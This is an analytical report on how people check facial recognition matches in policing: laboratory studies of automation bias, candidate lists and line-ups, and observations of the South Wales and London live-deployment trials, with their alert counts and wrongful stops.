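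The 2024 study of trust by Carragher and colleagues used the same plan with 160 US participants, who judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with help from a system that was 95% accurate. Average accuracy in these experiments and the time-pressure one was as follows:

| Experiment | Software alone | People alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
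| Carragher and Hancock, verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock, accuracy disclosed | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Carragher and Hancock, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Carragher and Hancock, poor software | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Carragher and colleagues | 95.0% | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Hua and colleagues | 92.3% | 65.3% | 78.9% |

Wherever the software was good, people improved with its help but still did worse than the software alone. They must have overruled some of its correct verdicts, because a person who accepted every verdict would have scored exactly as well as the software. In the experiment in the first row, the software was wrong on 2 of the 84 pairs and the people it helped were wrong on about 14. At most 2 of their mistakes could have come from accepting a wrong verdict, so at least about 12 came from overruling correct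 ones.

Participants also followed wrong verdicts, and their accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on the two pairs of strangers that the software in that experiment wrongly called "same". By a rough estimate from the averages in the 2024 study, participants overruled about 7% of correct verdicts and went along with about 44% of wrong ones. Without a verdict, they had been wrong on about 22% of the same difficult pairs, so a wrong verdict roughly doubled their error rate.

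Carragher and Hancock tried several changes that might have helped people use the software better. Telling them exactly how accurate it was made no significant difference, and neither did adding a similarity score to the verdict. In the last experiment, one group's software was wrong only on pairs that more than 89% of people had judged correctly without help, yet participants often failed to correct these errors. The poor software, whose verdicts were little better than chance, did not measurably harm people's performance, even when the researchers had told them only that it would be right on "most" pairs. People seem to find it much easier to notice that software is very bad than to find the occasional mistake of very good software.

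In the 2024 study, participants who trusted the system gained more from its help but did worse when it was wrong. The 130 who said beforehand that they trusted it improved by a median of 10 percentage points with its help, while the 30 who didn't trust it improved by about 6. On the two pairs that the system got wrong, the trusting group gave 1.06 correct answers on average and the distrustful group 1.33. This second comparison is less certain, because the researchers had not planned it in advance and the distrustful group was small. Still, it makes sense that people who trust an accurate system would score higher overall but catch fewer of its errors.

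Some participants beat the software, and 15 of the 160 got every pair right by accepting all its correct verdicts and rejecting both wrong ones. Those who matched or beat the system averaged 85.7% when working without it, against 79.2% for the rest. But the same score could come from very different behaviour. Of the 37 participants who matched the system's 95%, eight accepted every verdict, while another eight caught both of its mistakes but overruled two correct verdicts.

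Average accuracy treats these two ways of scoring 95% as equal, although a false acceptance and a false rejection have very different consequences for the police. It also includes pairs that the software labels "different", which the operator of a live system never sees. A force could reasonably decide that avoiding one wrongful stop is worth losing several correct alerts, and so might keep a human check even if it lowers overall accuracy. The experiments are therefore not a good argument for removing the operator, but they are strong evidence against assuming that an operator will catch whatever the software gets wrong.

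### When most matches are right

In most of these experiments, half the pairs were mismatches, meaning they showed two different people. Real operators may see a very different proportion, and people adjust to what they usually see. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about a quarter of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatches, but nearly half of them when only 10% were. Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals.

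Mueller and her team tested whether software helps in this situation. They recruited Londoners online and showed them 160 pairs of male faces chosen to reflect the city's ethnic mix. Only 16 pairs showed two different people. Participants judged each pair first on their own and then with the output of a real algorithm, which was right every time. The researchers told them that about 10% of pairs would be mismatches and that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

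Both groups became better at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, by about the same amount. Nobody got every pair right, although anyone could have done so by following the software. Those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "same", even before seeing it, and so more often failed to notice that a pair showed different people. Those who saw scores changed their confidence a lot when the score was far from the threshold and only a little when it was close. Without scores, people became equally confident about clear and borderline cases.

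Mueller and colleagues conclude that a bare verdict can bias people and recommend showing the score. Their evidence supports the recommendation better than it supports the claim that the verdict caused the bias. In a further experiment, 111 people who judged the same pairs without any software leaned towards "same" about as much as the verdict-only group had in its unaided answers. The rarity of mismatches seems to have been enough to produce most of that lean, and the scores then reduced it. The researchers also tested the groups in separate experiments, one after the other, rather than assigning people to them at random.

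Police would need to use scores with care. The researchers rescaled their scores so that the threshold was always 0.5, and explained to participants what the numbers meant. If a system's threshold is 0.6, an officer who sees a score of 0.64 may not realise that it is only just above the threshold.

The effect of rarity would also differ between police uses. An operator whose alerts are nearly all correct is in a similar position to Mueller's participants and may become too ready to accept matches. Someone who searches a custody database usually sees only wrong candidates and could become too ready to reject them. Neither prediction comes from an experiment with police, but both imply that a test with equal numbers of right and wrong matches could give misleading results about how operators behave at work.

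### From volunteers to police officers

The participants in these seven studies were students, online volunteers and people taking part in trials of biometric equipment. None of the studies tested police officers, and mistakes had no consequences for anyone. It is hard to predict how real consequences would affect the results. An officer who knows that a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest might look more carefully, but one searching for a dangerous suspect might be more ready to see a likeness. Mueller and colleagues suggest that officials who understand the consequences of missing a mismatch may show less bias, and call for a study of police and border staff to test this.

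The photographs were mostly better than those in police work, so volunteers may have found the task easier than an operator would. Some tests used natural pictures taken on different days, but none used the blurred security camera stills that police often have to use.

Police software may also produce harder false matches than any of these experiments included. Mansfield's estimate for NEC's live system, described earlier, works out at roughly one false match in 60 million comparisons. The strictest band in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment stopped at one in a million, and they expected reviewers to do even worse beyond it. The comparison is approximate because a poor video image can cause a false alert between two people who don't look much alike, which an officer may find easy to reject.

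The experiments also rarely combined a verdict with real software mistakes. Edakoth and colleagues used real mistakes by commercial software but showed no verdict. The other studies showed a verdict or label, but researchers had introduced nearly all the mistakes in it. The 2024 trust study included two real errors by an algorithm, and Mueller's algorithm made none. An operator who gets a false alert has to deal with a very similar face and a wrong verdict at the same time. This is probably harder than either alone, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

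Job experience in checking faces is not enough to remove these doubts. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which passport officers were no more accurate on average than untrained people, with individual officers scoring from 57% to 95%. Mueller and colleagues cite another study in which German passport officers outperformed novices, but those who had been in the job longer did worse.

Forensic facial examiners, who learn to compare faces feature by feature instead of relying on an overall impression, do reliably better than the public, as do super-recognisers. According to earlier work cited by Howard and colleagues, super-recognisers also require more likeness than other people before they judge a hard pair to be the same person, which should further reduce false acceptances. Edakoth and colleagues think trained examiners would probably have caught more of the false matches in their study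 than the volunteers did, but they didn't test any examiners.

Howard and colleagues note that examiners may spend weeks or months on a forensic comparison. An operator at a live deployment has far less time. Hua and colleagues cite an experiment in which examiners, like novices, did worse when they saw the faces for two seconds than for thirty. Hiring skilled people would probably still help a live operation, but by less than their results on an untimed test would suggest.

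The evidence is mixed on whether people who are good at matching faces alone are also good at using the software. Carragher and Hancock found no significant link between how well people matched faces alone and how much the software improved their sensitivity. In Mueller's experiment with verdicts only, people who did better alone also gained a larger share of the improvement open to them. In the 2024 trust study, three people got all 40 pairs right without help, then made one, two and three mistakes on the next 40 with the software. The software may not have caused those mistakes, because the pairs were different and a perfect score is partly luck. Still, a force that selects operators by their unaided scores can't be sure it has found the people who will correctly overrule the software.

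People and software can do better together than either alone if they judge the faces independently and their answers are then combined statistically. Carragher and Hancock cite experiments that achieved this, as do Hua and colleagues. The gain depends on the person not knowing the software's answer. In Hua's and Mueller's experiments, having participants answer before they saw the software's verdict was not enough, because they could still change their answers afterwards. On average, they still did worse than the software. An operator checking a live alert has even less independence, because the alert already shows that the software has found a possible match.

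## Experiments on candidate lists and photo line-ups

After a retrospective search, the operator compares the probe image with a whole list of faces. If the right person is on the list, she can still pick somebody else or reject everyone. If the right person isn't on it, any pick is a mistake. The Scottish figures given earlier suggest that this happens very often.

The software fills the candidate list with the strangers who look most like the probe image, and each extra face gives the operator another chance to accept a wrong match. The volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment accepted 8.5% of the easiest wrong matches. If an operator judged eight such strangers separately at that rate, the chance of accepting at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.085)^8, or about 51%. This is only a rough estimate, because real operators can compare candidates with one another and may require a closer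 likeness when there are many.

### Eight lookalikes from a million passports

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on candidate lists from a real passport system. Australian passport staff used Cognitec software to catch people applying under a second name. The researchers used photographs of 1,224 applicants, and the software searched more than a million passport pictures for the eight strangers most similar to each applicant. In half the trials, the researchers replaced the least similar stranger with an earlier photograph of the applicant. For adults, this photograph was nearly ten years old on average. Thirty-six students judged 300 lists each, with the faces in random positions and no time limit for any single list.

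The students were right on 45% of lists for applicants in their forties, 41% for teenagers and young adults, and 39% for children. Half the lists did not contain the applicant, so rejecting every list would have scored 50%, though it would have identified no applicants. The students scored lower because they often picked strangers. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly* (2018), an article by one of the researchers, puts the share of wrong picks at 40%.

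In a second experiment, White and colleagues gave everyone 18 seconds per list. The 24 passport officers, who used this software at work and checked about 60 lists a day, were right 48.1% of the time, about the same as a comparison group of 48 students and members of the public (47.6%). Seven specialist facial examiners, who investigated suspected fraud, did better, scoring 69.1%. Individual staff scores ranged from 20% to 85%, and staff with more years in the job were no more accurate. One likely reason is that people can't learn from practice if nobody tells them which of their decisions were wrong.

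The examiners' advantage came from picking fewer wrong faces, whether or not the applicant was on the list. When he was on it, they were as likely as the others to reject the whole list. Specialists could therefore reduce the number of innocent people who come under police suspicion, but they could still miss suspects the software has found. With only seven examiners, the size of their advantage is uncertain. A rough calculation from the spread of their scores puts the average for examiners like them between about 53% and 85%.

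White and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which people made errors on 30% of ten-face line-ups that researchers had put together by hand. Those photographs were taken on the same day, while the passport pictures were taken years apart. This could explain why people often failed to find an applicant who was on the list, but not why they did so badly when the applicant was absent. The better explanation is that software searching a million faces finds closer lookalikes than researchers can. Participants also did slightly better with non-white applicants than with white ones (52% against 48%), although people usually find faces of another race harder. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software may have found closer lookalikes for white applicants. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result is tentative.

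White and colleagues suggested that police and passport agencies could halve the software's benchmark score to estimate the combined accuracy of software and operator, but this is too simple. The benchmark counts only searches for people who are in the database, while the human score also includes lists without the right person. The factor of one half would also change if the right person appeared on fewer than half the lists, and White and colleagues cite an estimate that only one passport application in 400 is fraudulent.

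The software in that experiment is now more than ten years old, but better software does not necessarily make the operator's job easier. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Clothier and colleagues that compared lists from older and newer algorithms. People made more mistakes with the newer algorithms' lists, whether or not the right person was on them, because the strangers were more alike. A force could still gain from the newer software, which puts the right person on the list more often, but it would have to test the software and operators together to find out.

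### Longer lists

A longer candidate list is more likely to include the right person, but it also gives the operator more strangers to reject. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested this trade-off with inexperienced and experienced reviewers. The experienced reviewers, Australian government employees who compared faces at work, judged lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. With 100 faces, both groups picked more strangers, found the right person less often, took longer and felt less confident.

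Heyer and colleagues found that reviewers usually reached correct answers quickly. When a first search through the faces failed, they seemed to start guessing. This gives supervisors some reason to be more suspicious of a match that an operator finds only after a long search, although a test would have to confirm the pattern with police images.

A search leads to the right person only if the software lists him and the operator then picks him, so the success rate is the chance that he is listed multiplied by the chance that the operator picks him when he is listed. Suppose a list of 10 includes the right person 90% of the time, and the operator picks him in 60% of those cases. The search then succeeds 54% of the time. If a list of 100 raises the first figure to 95% but lowers the second to 50%, success falls to about 48%, and the operator could mistakenly pick any of 90 more faces.

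A long candidate list adds little when the photographs are good, because modern software nearly always ranks the right person first. Longer lists could be more useful for blurred images, where the right person may rank lower. Police do use very long lists. Michigan State Police had 243 candidates in the search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams.

### Layout and similarity percentages

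Italian police use a system called SARI Enterprise, which always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage. Operators can view four or eight at a time, and police sometimes tell them to ignore the percentages. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the layout or the percentages affected people's choices.

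They recruited 180 young adults, mostly women and none of them experts, and divided them into nine groups of 20. Each person studied a face for five seconds, then looked for it in a list of 50, and did this for ten lists, half of which contained the right person. Some groups saw a grid of several faces (the paper gives both six and eight), others saw four in a column, and others saw one at a time. For each layout, one group saw no percentages, another saw them with an explanation, and the last saw them but had instructions to ignore them. Anyone could open a candidate's picture beside the original. These are the shares of lists that each group judged correctly:

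| Layout | No percentages | Percentages shown | Shown, but told to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 65% | 65% | 73% |
| Four at a time | 63% | 51% | 55% |
| One at a time | 65% | 58% | 48% |

Overall, after adjustment for age, people using the grid were right on 67% of lists, compared with 57% for those who saw one face at a time and 56% for those who saw four. The grid helped mainly when the right person was not on the list. In those cases, people wrongly picked somebody on 28% of lists with the grid, 40% with one face at a time and 41% with four, although the difference between the grid and one face at a time was not quite significant.

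Naser and colleagues therefore recommend the grid, but nearly all of its advantage came from the groups that saw percentages. Without percentages, the three layouts were almost equal. Percentages may do harm when people view a few faces at a time. When the right person was absent and faces appeared one at a time, people wrongly picked somebody on 24% of lists without percentages, 44% with them and 52% when they saw percentages but were told to ignore them. However, the percentages had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, either on average or in combination with the layout. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, but chance could also have produced the pattern in the table.

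Among people who saw one face at a time, those told to ignore the percentages opened an average of 47 side-by-side comparisons over the ten lists, compared with 27 in each of the other groups. The extra checking did not make them more accurate. Across the experiment, people who made more comparisons did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.18). Naser and colleagues suggest that the effort of ignoring the numbers led people to adopt a poor strategy. But people who find a list difficult probably also check more, so the comparisons may not have caused the mistakes.

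The task relied partly on memory, because participants had to reopen the original picture to see it again. An operator can usually keep the probe image in view. The lists also mixed real photographs with artificial faces, and all the faces were white.

### Random scores and criminal records

Some systems also show biographical details such as a candidate's criminal record. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested the effects of scores and biographies on 149 US residents recruited online. Twice, with different faces each time, participants compared a real surveillance image of a suspect with three candidates, rated how similar each one looked, and chose one of them or "none of them". The researchers had found the candidates through a reverse image search on Google and presumed they were innocent, so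 every choice of a candidate was wrong.

In one task, the candidates had scores of 98, 90 and 84, which the researchers assigned at random. On a seven-point scale, people gave the face with the highest score an average similarity rating of 4.2, compared with 3.6 for the middle one and 3.2 for the lowest. Yet the scores had no detectable effect on whom people chose. Of the 110 who chose somebody, 35% chose the candidate with 98, 32% the one with 90 and 34% the one with 84. The order of the candidates could also explain the difference in ratings, because the one with 98 always appeared first and the one with 84 last.

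In the other task, the researchers randomly gave one candidate a history of similar crimes and a recent release on parole. Another had been in prison when the crime happened, and the third had served in the US Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51% chose the man with the similar convictions, 26% the man who had been in prison and 23% the former coastguard. So a made-up criminal record roughly doubled a candidate's chance of a wrongful identification. The man in prison had an alibi, but Stewart and Kukucka suspect that many participants noticed his imprisonment without realising this. Participants did very badly when tested on what they remembered about the candidates, which suggests that many had not read the details closely.

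The experiment can't establish that biographies influence choices while scores do not, because all the faces in the task with scores were white and all those in the task with biographies were Black, while 69% of participants were white. Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that people may be more open to suggestion when they judge faces of another race. Their claim that both kinds of bias hindered identification is too strong for the scores, which changed the similarity ratings but not the choices.

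The finding about biographies raises a problem for investigators. A man's earlier robberies may be a reason to look into him, but they are not evidence that his face matches the picture. If his record leads an operator to accept the match, and an investigator then treats the record as a separate point against him, the record has been counted twice. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* also reports that background information can influence judgements about faces. Accuracy in that experiment was unrelated to scores on the CFMT+, a face memory test used to find super-recognisers, so a high score on that test may not identify operators who can do the job well.

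### A lookalike in a photo line-up

After an operator accepts a candidate, police may show his photograph to a witness. A photo line-up in the United States commonly has six pictures, one of the suspect and five of *fillers*, people known to be innocent. The fillers protect an innocent suspect because a witness who guesses should pick a filler five times out of six. This works only if the suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, but a suspect from a facial recognition search is in the line-up because he looks like the culprit.

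Argueta and colleagues tested how much this matters with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. They used police booking photographs of Black men, the largest group in their collection, and chose eight men to play culprits. For each culprit, a facial recognition algorithm searched collections of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images for the most similar stranger, who took the suspect's place in a line-up. The five fillers were the same whichever suspect appeared. They were the faces the algorithm ranked 21st to 25th for similarity in the 5,000-image collection. In another version of the line-up, the suspect was the real culprit.

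Each student took part in six line-ups, all with different culprits. To learn a culprit's face, the student sorted eight photographs into those that showed him and those that did not. After a short break, the student looked at the six line-up pictures one at a time and said whether each was the culprit. The students responded as follows:

| Suspect in the line-up | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
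|---|---|---|---|
| Real culprit | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 20% | 42% | 38% |

When the lookalike came from the largest collection, students picked him more than twice as often as the lookalikes from the smaller ones. He received about a third of all picks, whereas an innocent suspect in a fair line-up should receive about a sixth. Correct rejections of the whole line-up also fell, from nearly 60% to 38%.

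The size of this effect is uncertain. Only six lookalikes came from the largest collection, and students picked them 21 times in 104 line-ups, so one or two very close resemblances could account for much of the increase. Students also picked fillers more often in these line-ups, although the fillers for each culprit never changed, but this difference was not significant. One reason for it may be that the researchers used the largest collection only in the second half of the experiment, after replacing two of the culprits. Results were almost the same for collections of 500 and 5,000 images, so they don't show a steady rise in mistakes as the collection grows.

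Still, police search far larger collections than this, so the lookalikes they find probably resemble the culprit more closely. On the algorithm's scale, the average similarity between culprit and lookalike rose from 0.18 with 500 images to 0.41 with 24,000. An operator who chooses from the top of the list, instead of taking the first face, might rule out some of these lookalikes. Argueta and colleagues doubt that this would change their overall conclusion, because all the top candidates in a large search tend to resemble the probe image. They did not test this.

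They also conclude that larger collections make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Students who picked somebody rated their confidence at an average of 5.8 out of 10 for the smallest collection, 5.4 for the middle one and 6.2 for the largest. Only the difference between the middle and largest collections was significant. These averages also include students who picked fillers, so they don't measure confidence in the lookalike alone.

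### Why the witness does not corroborate the match

When a witness picks the software's candidate from a line-up, the choice may not independently confirm the match. The software selected him because he looks like the person in the probe image, and the witness may have picked him for the same reason. If he is an innocent lookalike, that resemblance can cause both errors. Argueta and colleagues list nine wrongful arrests, including those of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, in which a witness mistakenly identified someone from such a line-up.

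The students' results give a rough measure of how much weaker a witness's pick is as evidence when the lookalike comes from a larger set of images. They picked the real culprit 55% of the time and the lookalike from 500 images 8% of the time, so a pick was nearly seven times as likely if the suspect was guilty. With the lookalike from 24,000 images, it was less than three times as likely. Suppose the police have good reason, before the line-up, to think there is a 10% chance that they have the right man. A pick would raise that to about 43% with the 500-image lookalike, but only to about 23% with the 24,000-image one. An investigator who assumed that an innocent suspect would have no special resemblance to the culprit would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

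So the witness's choice still adds some evidence, particularly if the witness saw the culprit clearly and the camera did not. It isn't corroboration in the sense used here, because the match put the suspect in the line-up and the witness is judging the same likeness that produced the match. A witness who has only watched the video adds even less, because they are comparing the same two faces that the software compared. Corroboration would have to come from something that an innocent lookalike is unlikely to share with the culprit, such as a fingerprint at the scene or possession of the stolen goods.

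### Remedies tested and remedies proposed

The best-supported remedies for mistakes with candidate lists are specialist examiners and shorter lists. The specialists White and colleagues tested did much better than other passport staff, but still made mistakes on nearly a third of lists. They had only 18 seconds per list, so they might do better in a police laboratory. White and colleagues also proposed selecting staff by testing them on realistic lists. The wide range in individual scores makes this sensible, but they didn't test whether people selected this way make fewer mistakes at work.

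Heyer and colleagues' results support avoiding very long candidate lists. They don't give one ideal length for every search, because the best length depends on how often the software ranks the right person near the top, which in turn depends on image quality. A force could measure how often this happens by searching for people it knows are in its database, using pictures like those in its real cases.

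The evidence for hiding similarity scores is weaker than its advocates suggest. The Italian experiment found no significant benefit from hiding percentages or from telling people to ignore them. Stewart and Kukucka always showed scores in that part of their experiment, so they couldn't measure the effect of hiding them. In the one-pair experiments by Mueller and colleagues, scores helped people recognise borderline cases. As a compromise, Stewart and Kukucka suggest that the operator record a decision before seeing the score and document any later change. A supervisor could then at least see when the score had changed the operator's mind.

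The evidence for shuffling candidate lists comes mainly from research on fingerprints. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled fingerprint search results before examiners saw them. The examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was. Operators who compare faces may well do the same, but none of the face experiments described here compared a ranked list with a shuffled one. White and colleagues shuffled all their lists, and their participants still made mistakes on about half of them. Shuffling also discards useful information if the software usually ranks the right person first, so it makes most sense for a short list in which the operator will examine every face.

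Researchers disagree about whether operators should see candidates one at a time. Stewart and Kukucka recommend it, because research on eyewitnesses suggests that it discourages people from choosing whoever looks most like the culprit. Naser and colleagues found that people who saw one face at a time did worse than those who saw a grid, at least when percentages were on the screen. Neither experiment used police operators, so a force has no firm basis for choosing a layout unless it runs its own test.

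Stewart and Kukucka also propose removing biographical details and having a second person check the match without knowing the first person's decision. Their results give a good reason to remove criminal records, though they did not test a list with no biographies. Another proposal is to add faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had already died. An operator who picks an innocent stranger from a candidate list may never find out, but picking one of these added faces would clearly be a mistake. A force could count such mistakes to estimate the operator's error rate. Yuen (2024), in *Face Matching Lineups*, applied this idea to identification from video.

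Argueta and colleagues measured the problem in photo line-ups but did not test a solution. Choosing fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does would spread mistaken picks more evenly between the suspect and the fillers, but would probably also make the real culprit harder to identify. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 avoids the problem earlier by requiring police who have used facial recognition to identify a suspect to have other evidence that he committed the crime before they hold a line-up.

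## What observers and police figures show about live deployments

At a live deployment, the operator checks the match while the person in the picture is walking away. Researchers watched British officers do this between 2017 and 2019, when the software was wrong far more often than it is now. Police forces have since published much larger counts of faces, alerts and arrests. Recorded false alerts have become rare, but the counts give little idea of how well operators judge the alerts they receive.

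### Operators in South Wales

*An evaluation of South Wales Police's use of automated facial recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) covered deployments from May 2017 to March 2018. According to Cardiff University's *Evaluating the Use of Automated Facial Recognition Technology in Major Policing Operations* (2018), the evaluation concluded that the technology helped police find people they would probably have missed, but only with considerable investment and changes to the way police worked.

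Fussey, Davies and Innes (2021), in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, later combined the Welsh findings with observations from London. At the Champions League football final in Cardiff in 2017, the system produced 2,632 alerts over four days, of which operators judged only 78, or 3%, to be credible. The watchlist included photographs of greatly varying quality from foreign police forces and surveillance operations. Observers noted a delay of 90 seconds between the camera recording a face and the alert appearing. Operators became bored and frustrated as they dismissed one false alert after another.

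The force gradually raised its threshold from 0.55 to 0.59 and began using a better algorithm partway through the trial. Across the other 11 events, operators judged 80 of 268 alerts credible, or about 30%. These are the operators' own judgments, so they don't show how often the operators were right.

The observers also saw one operator come to trust the system less after his van produced few correct alerts while colleagues elsewhere in the city were making arrests. The force's trainers had told operators to ignore similarity scores, but operators often read high scores aloud and seemed to be influenced by them. Some officers also took the person's suspected offence into account, much as criminal records influenced Stewart and Kukucka's volunteers.

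### Forty-two alerts in London

*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) compares operators' decisions about matches with what happened in the street. Fussey observed the last six of the Met's ten trial deployments, from June 2018 to February 2019. He spent most of his time in the control room, usually a police van. Operators there had instructions to accept a match if it was more likely than not to be right. When they accepted one, they radioed a description to officers nearby, who tried to find the person and check their identity.

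The system produced 46 alerts at a threshold of 0.55. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before the engaging officers were in place, and a repeat alert for someone whom officers had already stopped that day. Their alert-by-alert records give these results for the remaining 42:

| Deployment | Alerts | Rejected | Person lost in crowd | Wrong person stopped | Right person stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
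| Stratford, June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| **All six** | **42** | **16** | **4** | **14** | **8** |

Officers tried to stop 26 people and reached 22, of whom the software had correctly identified eight (36%). If the operators had applied the "more likely than not" standard, more than half of the matches they accepted should have been correct. The 2021 article reports 43 alerts and nine correct matches for the same deployments because it includes the repeat alert.

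Fussey and Murray call the human judgement of matches "extremely unreliable", but it did remove some errors. If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, the human check raised the share of right matches from 21% (8 of the 38 alerts that ended in a rejection or a stop) to 36%. The London check still let through 14 of 30 wrong matches, or 47%, and that rate would be higher if any of the rejected matches were right. The volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment accepted between 8.5% and 21% of wrong matches, although they had an easier task.

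Officers became more sceptical as the trial went on. They accepted all five alerts in Stratford, all of which were wrong. The first rejection came during the third deployment, when the software matched a passer-by to a much older woman. From then on, operators disagreed with the software more often.

Similarity scores from Soho and Romford suggest that a slightly higher match threshold could have protected passers-by from wrong stops better than the operators did. Fussey and Murray give scores for the 17 people stopped there. All nine wrong matches scored between 0.55 and 0.60, while six of the eight right ones scored 0.61 or more. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong stops but missed two of the right matches. However, 17 cases are very few, and this threshold fits them so well partly because it was chosen after seeing the results.

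A correct match did not always justify a stop, because the watchlist was sometimes out of date. One of the eight people correctly matched was no longer wanted, and officers let them go. Another said that the courts had already dealt with the offence on the watchlist, and officers arrested them for a less serious one. One person whom the software had matched wrongly turned out to be wanted for something else, and officers arrested them.

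### The presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to stop a person the system had flagged unless something clearly ruled out the match. Several working practices contributed to this tendency.

Operators sometimes radioed a description before they had finished comparing the pictures, which gave officers a better chance of finding the person in time. But officers tried to stop the person every time this happened, even when the operators eventually decided that the match was wrong. Fussey and Murray suggest that operators should make clear whether they want officers to watch someone or stop them.

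Operators in London always settled disagreements with each other in favour of a stop. Fussey and colleagues report that operators in South Wales did not, so the London officers chose this practice and the technology did not require it.

Engaging officers could also overrule the operators. In Romford, they carried handheld devices that received alerts at the same time as the control room and displayed possible matches below the 0.55 threshold. The Met intended the devices partly as a second check on matches operators had accepted. Officers with the devices never rejected a match the control room had accepted, but often acted on matches it had rejected. At the last deployment, their judgment was decisive in at least five stops, and they were right twice.

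A second opinion increases the number of wrong stops if either officer can order one alone. Suppose that two officers each accept 21% of wrong matches, as Edakoth's volunteers did with the hardest pairs, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must agree before a stop, about 4% of wrong matches lead to a stop (0.21 × 0.21). If either can decide alone, about 38% do (1 − 0.79 × 0.79). Real officers would tend to make the same mistakes because they see the same faces, so the difference would be smaller, but letting either officer order a stop would still be riskier.

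One of the people wrongly stopped was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plain-clothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street, where an identity check showed that he was not the person on the watchlist. Fussey and Murray, one of whom saw the stop, describe him as visibly distressed. The officers had not waited for the decision of the control room, which later judged the match not credible.

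Officers sometimes corrected an operator's mistake by stopping someone without the operators' agreement. In Soho, one officer left the van to stop someone while colleagues inside were coming to think that the age difference ruled out a match. The match was correct, and was the only one confirmed that day. In Romford, operators rejected another match, but officers in the street stopped the person anyway and made an arrest. These are rare recorded examples of false rejections, or near ones, and they came to light only because officers acted before or against the operators' decision.

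### Time, distance and boredom

In Stratford, the engaging officers stood so close to the cameras that a matched person would pass them within seconds, which left the operators almost no time to think. Standing further away gave the operators more time but made officers more likely to lose the person. Fussey and Murray argue that police should choose positions that allow a proper check, even if they lose some people. Laboratory evidence gives some support to this, since participants in Hua and colleagues' study made worse first judgements when they had only two seconds to look.

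Faulty equipment used up more of the time. During a deployment in Soho, the van's radio and the officers' tablets both failed, and an operator decided almost instantly and ran after a matched person instead of calling a colleague. Officers looked at the pictures again afterwards and noticed that the person on the watchlist had moles and that the two people's eyes were different colours.

Long periods without an alert may also have encouraged stops. The second Stratford deployment produced one alert in ten hours, which matched a woman to someone on the watchlist for serious firearms offences. Control room staff reacted quickly. Officers lost her in the crowd, but she was found again on the shopping centre's security cameras and turned out to be the wrong person. Fussey and colleagues suggest that bored operators may welcome an alert as a chance to do something. This is plausible, but one alert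 can't establish it, and the Welsh operators were bored because they had too many alerts.

Officers also received mixed messages about the software. At briefings, senior staff told them that an alert never proved identity and that human judgement was critical, but one officer described the system as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". *Policing faces* (Urquhart and Miranda, 2021) reports considerable scepticism about live facial recognition among the 26 frontline officers interviewed.

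The observers' account is limited because only one researcher watched the London deployments, officers knew he was there, and 42 alerts are too few to separate the effects of time pressure, boredom and confidence in the software. Officers may also have seen a quick identity check as a reasonable way to resolve a doubt, rather than believing the software was right. The figures and the experience of the person stopped would be much the same in either case.

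### How an alert changes who looks suspicious

Police normally stop someone because an officer recognises them or notices what they are doing. In a live deployment, suspicion starts with the software, and Fussey and colleagues argue that officers become intermediaries who interpret its alerts and act on them. They borrow the sociologist David Matza's distinction between *incidental suspicion*, which starts from a crime and follows the evidence to a person, and *bureaucratic suspicion*, which starts from people already on police records. A watchlist made from custody photographs directs officers' attention to people the police have dealt with before, and an alert extends that suspicion to anyone who resembles them.

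This argument is an interpretation of what the researchers saw. They did not compare how officers treated the same people with and without an alert, so they couldn't measure how much an alert changes an officer's view. But one incident in Stratford fits the argument well. Police stopped a man because of how he reacted to a knife-detection arch, questioned him and concluded that he had done nothing wrong. Minutes later, the cameras wrongly matched him to someone on the watchlist, the operators accepted the match, and officers stopped him again.

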